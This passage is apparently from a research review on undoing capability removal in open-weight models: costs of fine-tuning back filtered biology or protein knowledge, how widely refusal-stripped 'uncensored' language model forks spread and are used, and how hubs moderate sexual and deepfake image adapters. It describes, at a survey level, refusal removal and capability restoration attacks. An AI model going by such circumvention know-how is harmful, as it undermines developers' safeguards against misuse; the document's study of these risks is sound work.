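Shilov and colleagues reserve a few of the model's components for the unwanted subject, here biology. When the model trains on biology, only those components change. When it trains on text clearly about something else, the developer switches them off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, the same as with the stricter filter. Training with this method took about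 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

Mistakes in sorting the data also do less harm with this method than with filtering. A document that a filter misses affects the whole model, whereas with this method it mostly changes the reserved part, which already handles the subject. In a test where Spanish was the unwanted language, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

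*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a separate module to a model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. With only half the text labelled, the method worked better than filtering. The filtered models had as much knowledge of the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model has 85% of the way through training, while for the modular model the figure was 60%.

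The researchers tested restoration only with a small attack of about half a million tokens. They expect that more data would bring back part of the capability, as it does with filtering. They included general scientific papers in every model's training to rule out differences of style, so their comparisons are more trustworthy than those based on web pages alone.

Removable weights create a risk that filtering does not, because the developer still has the deleted module, and plugging it back in restores the capability completely. In one experiment, each module had 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If someone leaked that file, others could restore the capability by downloading it. A developer could avoid this by destroying the module, but would then lose the method's main advantage over filtering.

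### Whether data and skill are scarce enough

None of these methods makes the computing expensive for a determined person, so their value in practice depends on what that person lacks.

Somebody who has never fine-tuned a model has to learn how or find help, whether the job takes a minute or a day. A longer job then needs patience and a little money, but hardly any more knowledge. The protein researchers say that some people may currently lack the ability to fine-tune a language model, but a defence that multiplies the tokens needed by 20 does not make fine-tuning any harder to learn. Knowledge of the subject is the skill that remains scarce.

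OpenAI's test of gpt-oss suggests that expertise and specialist data may not be enough either. Its team had both, along with far more computing power than any of these experiments used, but OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the company's threshold for serious risk. Wallace and colleagues found that it stayed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself under the threshold. The test does not show how much it takes to restore a missing capability, because there is no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare it with, and the model may have kept much of its knowledge of biology. The limit may have been the general ability of an open-weight model from August 2025, in which case a stronger model could go further with the same data.

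If scarce data protects a filtered model, governments can try to keep that data scarce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes controlling access to a narrow set of new biological data that could give AI models dangerous abilities, while leaving most data open. The protein study offers some support for this approach. When the researchers removed data on only some viral families, the models lost ability mainly on those families, so knowledge of one family did not readily substitute for data on another. Controls on new data would not restrict sequences that are already public, and restoring the largest protein model cost under $80 because such sequences were available.

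### From medical papers to real hazards

Nearly all of these experiments use a harmless substitute for the capability that worries people, for good safety reasons. The substitute can make restoring that capability look easier or harder than it really is.

Medical examples understate how hard it is to restore knowledge of weapons. Medical text is plentiful, well organised and mostly correct, and exam questions can confirm that a model has learned it, whereas knowledge of weapons is scarce and hard to check. Glarou and Jaggi state that their results do not establish the same trends for truly hazardous capabilities.

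The definition of restoration, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. A filtered model counts as restored when it matches an otherwise identical unfiltered model across a whole subject, but a dangerous user may need help with only one step of one project. That could take far less text, and a few documents in the prompt might be enough without any fine-tuning.

Protein models are closer to the real concern because developers release them with the same kind of data missing. But the tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert that into the risk of someone making a dangerous virus. ESM-2 models are also weaker on viral proteins than several rivals. The price of $47–79 shows that users can cheaply undo a filter when the data is public, but it doesn't show that they gain a dangerous capability by doing so.

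None of the experiments measured the cost of restoring nudity to an image generator. Viral proteins are probably the closest comparison among the subjects tested, because in both cases the data is public and the models are fairly small.

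## How many people use uncensored language models

Users can easily remove a language model's refusals. The resulting uncensored models answer requests the original would refuse, but they have no new knowledge, so they don't test whether capability removal works. They do show how many people want a less restricted model and how a modified model spreads. A version with a restored capability would spread through the same hubs, repackagers and programs.

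Uncensored models are free and easy to find. If most people ignore them, most would probably also ignore a version with removed capabilities restored, which costs more to make. But if a large share of users choose uncensored models, a developer can't assume that habit will keep people on the official model.

### How 10a Labs counted the forks

The most detailed survey is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. It covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched the site for 55 terms that makers of uncensored models use, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 repositories (a repository is the page and files for one upload) and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to sort them into types.

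GPT-5 classed 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as blends of several models, and 178 as datasets for removing safeguards. The other 5,367, or 30%, had nothing to do with the subject.

Nobody checked a sample of these decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The search also misses forks whose makers avoid the usual words, and anything on other hubs. Most importantly, 10a Labs counted repositories rather than downloads or users, so a fork that nobody has run counts as much as one with a million users.

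### Repackaging and what survives a takedown

Original uncensored models have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, most of them compressed to run on home computers. One maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while other makers' originals average fewer than two.

At least 1,055 accounts have published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest, with 2,905 copies, takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions with users on its request page. The third largest, which is affiliated with it, has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 are uncensored.

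10a Labs found no sign that makers and repackagers coordinate. Repackagers take whatever is public and in demand. Someone who restored a missing capability would therefore not need to know how to compress or promote the model. If enough people wanted the model, a repackager would probably convert it as part of their usual work.

The company argues that repackaging makes uncensored models almost impossible to withdraw. If a maker deletes an original, the copies stay up on other people's accounts, in other formats and on other sites, such as the download library of Ollama, a program for running models at home. The reasoning is sound for any model that has such copies, but the average of 2.4 doesn't show how many do. The average would be the same if half of the originals had no copies and the other half averaged 4.7. Several copies of one model can also come from a single account, in which case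 they would disappear together.

The second largest of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. The company writes that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but it gives no count. People who had already downloaded the files still have them, but others can get the same models only if another account had also packaged them. Researchers could check this by searching for each of the 936 by name.

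The best evidence on this point comes from a study of cybercrime, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that 33% of the uncensored models identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. Those models would remain available even if Hugging Face deleted them. The other two thirds might also be on smaller sites, or only on Hugging Face.

Downloads are even more concentrated than repackaging. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tracked 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. Five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads and 20 accounts had 85.8%. (The paper's abstract credits the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 of them, but the detailed results give it for five.)

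The same study seems to contradict 10a Labs on the importance of repackaging, but it probably undercounts downloads of compressed versions. It reports that these made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and Sokhansanj concludes that people mostly prefer the full-sized files. However, the largest repackaging account alone had 21.5% of all downloads. The study also counts every model without a compression label as uncompressed, and these labels are often missing on Hugging Face.

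### What happened when an automated tool appeared

In November 2025 people began to use a new tool that automates the removal of refusals. Makers published about 338 original uncensored models a month over the next four and a half months, up from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months. The number of accounts that had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool explains much of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. According to 10a Labs, people used it for 54% of the originals published in early 2026. If the total was about 338 a month, the other 46% comes to about 155, well above the earlier average of 89. This may be partly because that average covers almost two years. If output was growing during that time, the rate just before the tool appeared was higher. The tool's true share may also be larger than 54%, because some makers don't state their method (21% of all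 originals give no hint of it).

The tool also seems to have kept people interested for longer. Of those who used it, 48.7% published only one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

Other counts show the same trend. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified with one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR news report.

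These figures measure the supply of uncensored models, and the number of forks could quadruple without adding any users. Once uncensoring a model no longer takes skill and can be done in minutes, people will do it even for models that hardly anyone wants, including ones that already have an uncensored version.

Uncensored models are also the poorest guide to restored capabilities on this point. No tool comparable to those used to uncensor models can restore missing knowledge, because whoever restores it has to find the data first, so restoration is much less likely to suddenly become easier.

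### What people build with uncensored models

To measure actual use more closely, 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for programs that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of 44,705 candidates, 1,643 qualified. General chatbots made up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing programs another 16%. Only 92 were for sexual role-play or stories.

The researchers classed 411 of the programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. They called the other 75% ambiguous. They classed no program as harmless, even if it only summarised documents, because they regard choosing an uncensored model as deliberate.

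Lin and colleagues did a similar search and got a very different result. Of the 229 programs they found on GitHub, they judged that most had benign purposes and put only 14 (6%) in their malicious categories, all for sexual role-play or stories. Two people read each candidate and had to agree, while 10a Labs relied at least partly on automatic classification. The later study also covers more programs and a longer period. But some of the difference must come from definitions, so the 25% is better read as the upper end of a range than as a measurement.

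Few of the programs have an audience. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of seven each. A group of 109 programs built on one maker's models had 4,264 of those stars. Most of the rest are probably personal projects.

People created about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, several months before people began using the automated tool to upload large numbers of new forks to Hugging Face. 10a Labs links the faster growth instead to Ollama, which had become a convenient way to install models. Of the programs' instructions, 43% mention Ollama and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the programs. The company attributes this mainly to Dolphin's inclusion in Ollama's library, where a developer can install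 it with one command.

If this is right, people use the fork that is easiest to install and pay little attention to how many others exist. That would also support the argument that small obstacles deter people, since thousands of forks that take slightly more effort to install go almost unused.

However, the evidence shows only a match in timing. People were writing more AI programs of every kind in 2025, and many of them also use Ollama. To show that uncensored models had become more popular, the researchers would have to compare these programs with similar ones that run official models. If both groups grew fivefold, the share of developers who choose an uncensored model did not change. The monthly figures for programs also stop in late 2025, so the new forks had little time to affect them.

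### Why three studies give three totals

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models averaging 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads just over two months later. Both studies use public download counts from the same hub, so one would expect the later total to be higher.

| Study | Data up to | What it counts | Repositories | Downloads |
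|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | Any language model without proper safeguards | 11,598 | about 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Language models whose name, tags or description contain certain words | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | early March 2026 | Models with safeguards deliberately removed, their copies and blends, and related datasets | 12,360 | not counted |

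Most of the gap comes from the definition of "uncensored", which for Lin and colleagues includes models that never had any safeguards. They started with a set of models known to be censored or uncensored, mapped which models and datasets other models came from, and trained a program to infer whether those were censored. A model derived from an uncensored parent, or trained on data without refusals, usually counts as uncensored. This method includes forks that aren't advertised as uncensored, as well as their parent models.

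Seven of the ten most downloaded "uncensored" models are official releases from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, rather than forks. Together they account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads. Mistral published it without any moderation, so there were no refusals to remove, and people downloaded it as a general starting point for their own projects.

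Without them, about 107 million downloads remain, an average of about 9,200 per model. Even this average isn't typical of the forks. Only 7.9% of the models in the study had more than 10,000 downloads, so over 90% had fewer than the original average of 15,461.

Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", which excludes official releases like Mistral's but also misses forks with discreet names. The search terms include "roleplay", so the results include some models made for storytelling rather than to remove refusals. Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories. The total of 43.1 million could therefore be too high or too low, but it is much closer to the number of downloads of uncensored forks.

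### What share of downloads goes to uncensored models

To express 43.1 million as a share, we need the number of downloads of all language models. A study of Hugging Face's internal logs by Longpre and colleagues covers 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, but these include image generators, speech models and everything else on the hub. Text generators account for about 22% of downloads among the most popular models. If that share holds for the whole hub, the number of text generator downloads would be roughly 480 million.

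Dividing the studies' totals by these two figures gives four possible answers:

| Uncensored downloads | As a share of all models | As a share of text generators |
|---|---|---|
| 43.1 million (Sokhansanj) | 2% | 9% |
| 179 million (Lin and colleagues) | 8% | 37% |

None of the four percentages is a real share, because the totals count different things. Longpre and colleagues removed repeated downloads by the same user on the same day, while the other two studies use public figures that include them. Dividing a figure with repeats by one without them overstates the share by an unknown amount. The percentages also vary enough that someone could quote 2% to argue that uncensored models are a fringe interest, or 37% to raise the alarm.

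A better comparison uses the same kind of count on the same date. When Sokhansanj collected the data, the 8,608 uncensored repositories together had only slightly more downloads than one popular official model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million.

In September 2025, uncensored models probably had less than a tenth of all downloads of language models on Hugging Face, and perhaps only a few per cent. Lambert and Brand counted 476 million lifetime downloads of Meta's Llama models by March 2026. If only half of those had happened by September 2025, a cautious assumption for a family that dates from 2023, then Llama, the one Qwen model and all the uncensored forks would total about 320 million downloads. The forks would make up 13% of that total. This is a rough upper limit, because including the rest of the Qwen family, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and every other official model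 would lower the share much further.

Researchers could replace this estimate with a measurement. Sokhansanj published the list of repositories, and Longpre and colleagues are releasing each model's weekly downloads, with repeats removed. Looking up those repositories in the download data would give a share with the same kind of download count in the numerator and denominator.

### Official models and their forks in 2026

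Lifetime totals are also a poor measure of current use, and download counts for individual forks are much higher now than they were then. In June 2026, Hugging Face reported 3.06 million downloads over 30 days for one uncensored fork of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. That is equal to 7% of the lifetime downloads Sokhansanj found for all 8,608 repositories combined.

Forks of other models have far fewer downloads. The clearest comparison is for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The official version had 713,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, while an uncensored, repackaged version had 411, or about one for every 1,700 of the original. Both figures come from the site's list of the repackager's uploads, viewed about two weeks apart. Another fork of the same model may be more popular, but it would need about 79,000 downloads a month to make up a tenth of the combined total for it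 and the official version.

One uncensored fork of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model had 22,900 monthly downloads in June 2026, according to Hugging Face. The official version peaked at 5.6 million a month. Even if its monthly downloads had since fallen by 90%, the fork would have had about 4% as many.

Size is probably part of the reason the Qwen fork did so much better. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion weights, too many for most home computers, so its users are mainly companies and researchers with servers, who have little use for a fork made by a stranger. The people who want uncensored models are hobbyists, and they can run the Qwen model at home. In the survey by 10a Labs, 41% of the repositories were for models with three to eight billion weights, which fit on an ordinary laptop or graphics card.

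Age also matters. By June 2026, the Qwen fork was two months old, while Llama 4 Scout was more than a year old and people looking for an uncensored model had better options.

A fork with three million downloads a month is competing with official models. The newer official Qwen3.8-27B later had 7.67 million downloads in a month on Hugging Face. If the official Qwen3.6 model had been equally popular, the fork would have had 29% of the combined downloads. This share is only illustrative, because the two models differ in age and size and the counts come from different dates.

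The gap is wider in likes than in downloads. The official Qwen3.8 model had 19,400 likes and the fork of Qwen3.6 had 1,690, a ratio of 11 to one, compared with 2.5 to one for downloads. People may be reluctant to publicly like an uncensored model, or the fork's download count may include many repeats, since Hugging Face counts each file separately for some repackaged formats.

These comparisons show that no single figure describes the share of users who prefer an uncensored model. It may be close to zero for a large model that runs on companies' servers, and a substantial minority for a new model that fits on a gaming computer. An average across all language models would understate the share for the second group, where forks matter most.

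### From downloads to people

Uncensored models' share of downloads, even if known exactly, would not measure their share of users. A hobbyist can add ten downloads by trying ten forks in an evening, and someone who still uses the fork they installed last year adds no new ones.

Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other sources. An uncensored version of Qwen3 had 188,600 downloads on Ollama, and the three studies' totals include none of them. If 10a Labs is right that Ollama is the main route for developers, the missing downloads may be disproportionately important.

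Other people use uncensored models through websites, often without knowing which model they are talking to. Lin and colleagues examined directories of AI services and confirmed that 52 sites ran on openly available uncensored models. Sexual role-play was the most common purpose, offered by 37 of them. One such site had over 14,000 active users, according to statistics on its chat server, and users of 183 accounts there mentioned paying for a subscription. A few dozen services of that size would together have hundreds of thousands of users but add almost nothing to the download figures.

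Some companies take part more openly. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin. Repackagers produced 73 versions of that model, as they do with hobbyists' models. 10a Labs found 77 programs on GitHub that used either the model or Venice.ai's service.

Large general services seem to have little demand for uncensored models, or little interest in hosting them. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on the cloud service OpenRouter.

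No published figure gives even an approximate count of the people who use uncensored language models. The evidence supports an estimate of at least tens of thousands of regular users, and probably far more, but it isn't enough to tell whether there are several hundred thousand or several million.

### What people want from them

Makers' descriptions of their models give some idea of the demand. Lin and colleagues sorted the models they found by stated purpose, placing many in more than one group. The largest groups were uncensored content in general (44%) and sexual role-play (30%), while offensive cybersecurity accounted for 3.6%. Neither this study nor the one by 10a Labs has a category for biological weapons. The closest category in either is medical advice and anatomy, with 390 models (3.4%).

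This is weak evidence for the view that sexual content is a special case and that few people want dangerous scientific knowledge. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would not need to publish a model for that purpose. They could use a general uncensored model, and its download count would not show who used it.

Open criminal demand for these models also appears small. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 posts, of which 32 were relevant. Many of these posts advertised services built on the models. In the others, experienced users advised newcomers on which model to choose.

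Many ordinary users complain that official models refuse harmless requests. People who switch to uncensored models for that reason have no interest in the capabilities that worry developers. A developer could win some of them back by making the official model refuse less often, which would also reduce demand for repackaged models. A version that restores a deleted capability would attract only people who want that capability, so uncensored models probably have a larger audience than most restored versions would.

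### What users gain and what they lose

Uncensored models comply with more unsafe requests than official ones, as their makers promise. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models, which complied with 80.0% on average, and to five official models, which complied with 19.2%. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. An early version of the paper reported 74.1% for the uncensored models, and other work still cites that figure.

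The test counts a wide range of requests as unsafe, including instructions for making drugs and a poem in praise of Tibetan independence, which conflicts with Chinese rules. Partial answers count as compliance, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The official average also depends heavily on one DeepSeek model, which complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four models averaged about 14%.

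Lin and colleagues found a smaller difference in compliance with 55 other requests, 69% compared with 23%. They counted any reply as compliance unless it contained one of 227 stock refusal phrases. In a July 2026 test published in CTC Sentinel (2026), two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests.

That test included 25 models with their safeguards intact, and many of these also helped. Across all 27 models, only 57% of the replies were full refusals. Some people who want harmful answers can therefore get them from an official model and have no reason to look for a fork. Counts of uncensored models don't include these users.

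The effect of uncensoring on a model's quality is less clear. Sokhansanj writes that uncensored models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but all 50 requests in the study were unsafe. In the only related measurement, 0.6% of the uncensored models' replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the official models produced neither.

An uncensored fork of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads scored 83.8% on a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with 84.4% for the official model, a difference that could be chance. The drop was larger on questions designed to catch models that repeat popular misconceptions, from 40.3% to 34.5%, or from 58.3% to 51.4% with more lenient scoring. The fork's maker describes it as a crude version, so a more careful one might lose less. CTC Sentinel warns that removing refusals from the largest models is less certain to work and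 often makes them worse.

These losses matter little to people whose requests the official model keeps refusing. People who use a model for programming or homework are rarely refused, so they gain almost nothing from the uncensored fork, which is somewhat more likely to repeat common mistakes.

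## Whether model hubs can stop restored versions from spreading

Restored versions spread the way uncensored models do, because one person does the work and everyone else only has to find the result. A hub that refused to host the file wouldn't make the capability any harder to restore, but it would make the file harder to find, so some people would stay with the official model.

The best evidence on whether hubs can stop restored versions from spreading comes from studies of image models. Most of the forks in these studies add a drawing style, a cartoon character or a real person's face, and few restore something a developer took out on purpose. But the forks spread as restored versions would, and hubs have tried to remove some of them.

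### How Civitai spreads a modification

People who make adapters upload them to Civitai with a description, tags, sample pictures and the name of the base model each one works with. Visitors can search by tag, sort by downloads and look at pictures that other people made with an adapter. Civitai records which models and settings produced a picture, so a visitor who likes one can often find the files used to make it. Many models also run on the site, so visitors don't have to install them. Users tip creators in a virtual currency called Buzz and vote on which models to feature in the site's own generator.

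In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic report that people had uploaded more than 230,000 models by January 2025, about 94% of them adapters. They also list the 30 most downloaded adapters, of which at least 22 work with Stable Diffusion 1.5, three with Pony (an offshoot of SDXL) and at least two with SDXL. They identify none for the filtered versions, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1.

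This list is a rough substitute for Hugging Face's internal logs, and it could help explain why people stayed with version 1.5. It suggests that tools mattered more than nudity. Ten of the 30 adapters steer a model away from common faults such as badly drawn hands, while only six are for nudity or sex, judging by their names. Four of those six are for version 1.5. However, lifetime totals favour adapters for older models, and people who make sexual pictures also want well-drawn hands.

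One of the six, an adapter that improves SDXL's nude bodies, comes close to restoring a removed capability. In tests, the official SDXL was less likely to produce sexual images than earlier versions, probably because Stability AI had filtered its training data. The adapter, whose name refers to undressing people, had 363,060 downloads by January 2025, more than any other sexual adapter on the list.

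### How much of the traffic is sexual

Civitai grades every posted picture on a five-level scale, whose lowest level is safe for all ages. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of pictures above that level, which range from mildly suggestive to pornographic, rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The software that helps grade the pictures flags harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men, and women outnumbered men by about six to one in a sample of the posts. Such errors probably inflate the figure for every month, but they don't easily explain why it nearly doubled. The researchers think the site's rewards contribute to the trend, because creators earn more from whatever attracts attention. People who make landscapes may also have left for other services, which would raise the share even if nobody posted more suggestive or pornographic pictures.

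Downloads are better evidence of what people want to make than the pictures they choose to post. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied downloads on both main hubs. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with a total of 14.9 million downloads by the end of 2024. Some depict people who are hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depict women. One user had uploaded 975 of these models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

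The researchers then looked at 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, leaving out those with very few downloads. They labelled a variant as sexual if its name indicated that purpose, and as a deepfake if its name or description pointed to an identifiable person. Each cell of the table gives the share of variants, then the share of downloads. Download counts cover one month for Hugging Face and are lifetime totals for Civitai.

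| Variants | Labelled sexual | Labelled deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 4.6% / 9.3% | 0.3% / 0.05% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 3.4% / 12.6% | 14.5% / 3.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 3.3% / 3.4% | 11% / 8.5% |
| Flux, Civitai | 5.3% / 12% | 35% / 21% |

On Hugging Face, sexual variants are two to four times as popular as expected from their number. Deepfake variants are less popular than average, because each usually depicts one person whom few people are looking for. Celebrity models on Civitai averaged 433 downloads. Even a model with ten downloads can do great harm to the woman it depicts, but a hub that acted only against its most popular files would miss most deepfake models.

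The percentages for Hugging Face appear to leave out the official models. Two official Stable Diffusion models together had about 5 million monthly downloads, more than all the Stable Diffusion variants in the study combined. Adding those downloads to the total lowers the sexual variants' share from 9.3% to about 4%. For Flux, adding the most popular official version lowers their share from 12.6% to about 8%.

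### What labels miss

Labels probably miss much of the sexual use. At the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so creators could stay within the rules by posting non-sexual samples. Nearly 5,000 of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Some creators hinted at the purpose in the description instead. One explained that the training pictures were mostly explicit and that the results would tend to be explicit too.

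More adapters look sexual when judged by their training captions than by their names. Many adapter files still contain these captions. Wagner and Cetinic extracted them where they could from Civitai's 40,000 most downloaded models, and about half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual term. Judged by name alone, only 3–5% of the variants on Civitai are sexual. The samples differ, and a single sexual caption among hundreds doesn't make an adapter pornographic, so the true figure is probably between the two. But captions are harder to disguise than names, and a hub could read them automatically when somebody uploads a file.

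Neither method catches combinations of files that would pass inspection separately. For example, an adapter that reproduces an actor's face may have an innocent name and captions, but someone can run it on a checkpoint that another person tuned for nudity. Labels can also overstate misuse, since most of the sexual variants don't depict a real person, and adults may use them legally.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

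Civitai was already enforcing one rule effectively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for photorealistic depictions of minors. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month. A later study of eight hubs placed 1,105 listings in a category for minors in sexual contexts, but that category isn't limited to realistic pictures.

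In 2025 Civitai went further and banned all content depicting real people, including models that its old rules had allowed. Wagner and Cetinic note that when Civitai announced the ban, the main reason it gave was the need to comply with regulations. Civitai could not remove copies on people's own computers or in private groups. About 5,000 of the models then moved to Hugging Face, according to reporting by the journalist Maiberg that the researchers cite.

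Those 5,000 would be about one in seven of Civitai's celebrity models. They went to Hugging Face, whose written policy was already stricter because it prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. Hawkins and colleagues had still found almost 200 deepfake variants there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

The number of models that moved is a poor measure of whether the ban worked, because a copy may get far fewer downloads than the original. Suppose 1,000 people a month download an adapter from Civitai, and after the ban a copy on another site gets 150 downloads a month. The adapter is still available, but downloads have fallen by 85%. If the other 850 people switched to a different adapter that does the same job, the ban reduced use of that file but not of the capability.

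Nobody has published download counts for the 5,000 models from before and after they moved. Civitai's celebrity models had averaged more than 500,000 downloads a month, while the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face had about 78,000. The ban may have eliminated most downloads if the 5,000 were obscure models that a few collectors had saved, but very few if they were the most popular ones. Researchers could check which is true by matching the models on Hugging Face with Wagner and Cetinic's records, which include download counts from before the ban.

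### Tracking prohibited models across eight hubs

The broadest study of how such files move between sites is from September 2026. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked for image generators whose makers advertise a purpose that hubs prohibit or restrict. They searched Civitai, Hugging Face, five other hubs and CivArchive, a site that indexes models from elsewhere.

The researchers first collected the rules of the seven hubs that publish them (CivArchive has no published rules) and turned them into a list of ten categories. They then searched the sites for 99 related terms and found 42,906 checkpoints and adapters. They used GPT-5 to identify the 28,948 that generate images from text and to classify these by their descriptions, which placed 23,947 in at least one category. Two experts checked 500 of the classifications and agreed with 90%.

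The total includes any model whose purpose at least one of the seven hubs restricts, even if the hub hosting it does not. The largest group, with 17,499 models, is for sexualised poses, angles and props, which only three of the hubs restrict. Civitai and Hugging Face are not among those three. The second largest group has 9,623 models for explicit sexual content, and 9,065 models imitate copyrighted characters or similar material. A model can belong to several groups, so these figures overlap. The researchers also count each version of a model, and each copy on another site, as a separate model.

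Most of the models specialise in something their base model could already do to some extent. The researchers gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the specialised models and to 18 base models, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on the prompts that matched their advertised purpose, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommend. If a hub deleted the specialised models and kept the base models, users would lose some quality and convenience, but not much capability.

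Nearly two thirds of the models with a declared base derive from SDXL, mostly through two of its offshoots, Illustrious and Pony. Makers build on those two families rather than on the official version, so a hub that wanted to restrict sexual forks would gain more from removing one such checkpoint than from removing thousands of adapters. But people also use these families for ordinary anime drawings. Only 116 of the models are for FLUX.2, against 1,844 for FLUX.1. Black Forest Labs' filtering may be part of the reason, but FLUX.2 was also only about six months old when the data ended, and it is too large for many home computers.

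### How much the archive preserves

Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models are mirrored between hubs. This is the share of listings that name another site as their source or are labeled as copies, not the share of originals that have copies elsewhere. Of these 9,760 listings, 8,318 are on CivArchive, where every listing is a copy because the site publishes no originals. Without CivArchive, 1,442 of the remaining 15,629 listings are copies, or about 9%.

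The researchers also found that 997 models banned from Civitai were still available through CivArchive. These make up 11.99% of CivArchive's listings and about 4% of all the models, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives 11.99% as the share of all the models.

The study doesn't report how many models Civitai removed in total, so we can't tell how far the archive defeats Civitai's moderation. The archive would have saved 91% of the removed models if there were 1,100 of them, but only 5% if there were 20,000. CivArchive mostly duplicates what is available elsewhere, since 5,728 of its listings come from Civitai and Civitai still hosted more than four fifths of those.

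CivArchive grew suddenly after Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. It held 62% of all the models in the study created that month, and most of those date from 24 April. The researchers suggest that the new policy may have influenced where developers put their models, but thousands of people rarely act on the same day, and a bulk import by whoever fills the archive would produce the same pattern. Developers also kept publishing on Civitai, with 451 of the study's models appearing there in April and 446 in May.

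Listings on CivArchive average about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai. An archive is unlikely to get 15 times as many downloads per listing as the site it copies, so CivArchive may be showing a model's total downloads on the page of every version.

### Where the archive keeps its files

CivArchive mostly links to files stored on other sites, and its upload guide recommends Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 archived files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About a third of these repositories held more than 100 model files each, and two contained the same 9,982 files. Four fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, and people are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does.

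This may explain the gap between the reported migration and the later count. In 2025, 5,000 models of real people reportedly moved to Hugging Face, but in May 2026 Wang and colleagues found only 621 prohibited models of every kind listed on the site. Hugging Face may have deleted most of the 5,000, which would mean that moderation had worked. Or they may still be there, in repositories with no description for a search to match. In that case the files would only be harder to find, though a person who didn't know about the archive would probably never come across them.

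The archive is also vulnerable because it depends on Hugging Face. A quarter of its listings link to files there. Many others link to Civitai, but those links stop working once Civitai deletes the file, so the archive probably relies on Hugging Face more for the models that Civitai banned than for the rest. If Hugging Face acted against those 424 accounts, it could break many of the links at once.

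Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share fingerprints of the files they remove. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same code. Hugging Face could therefore recognise a copy of a banned Civitai model even if it had no name or description. The method would work well against archivists who upload exact copies in bulk, but it would not stop someone who altered the file first, because changing a single weight produces a completely different code.

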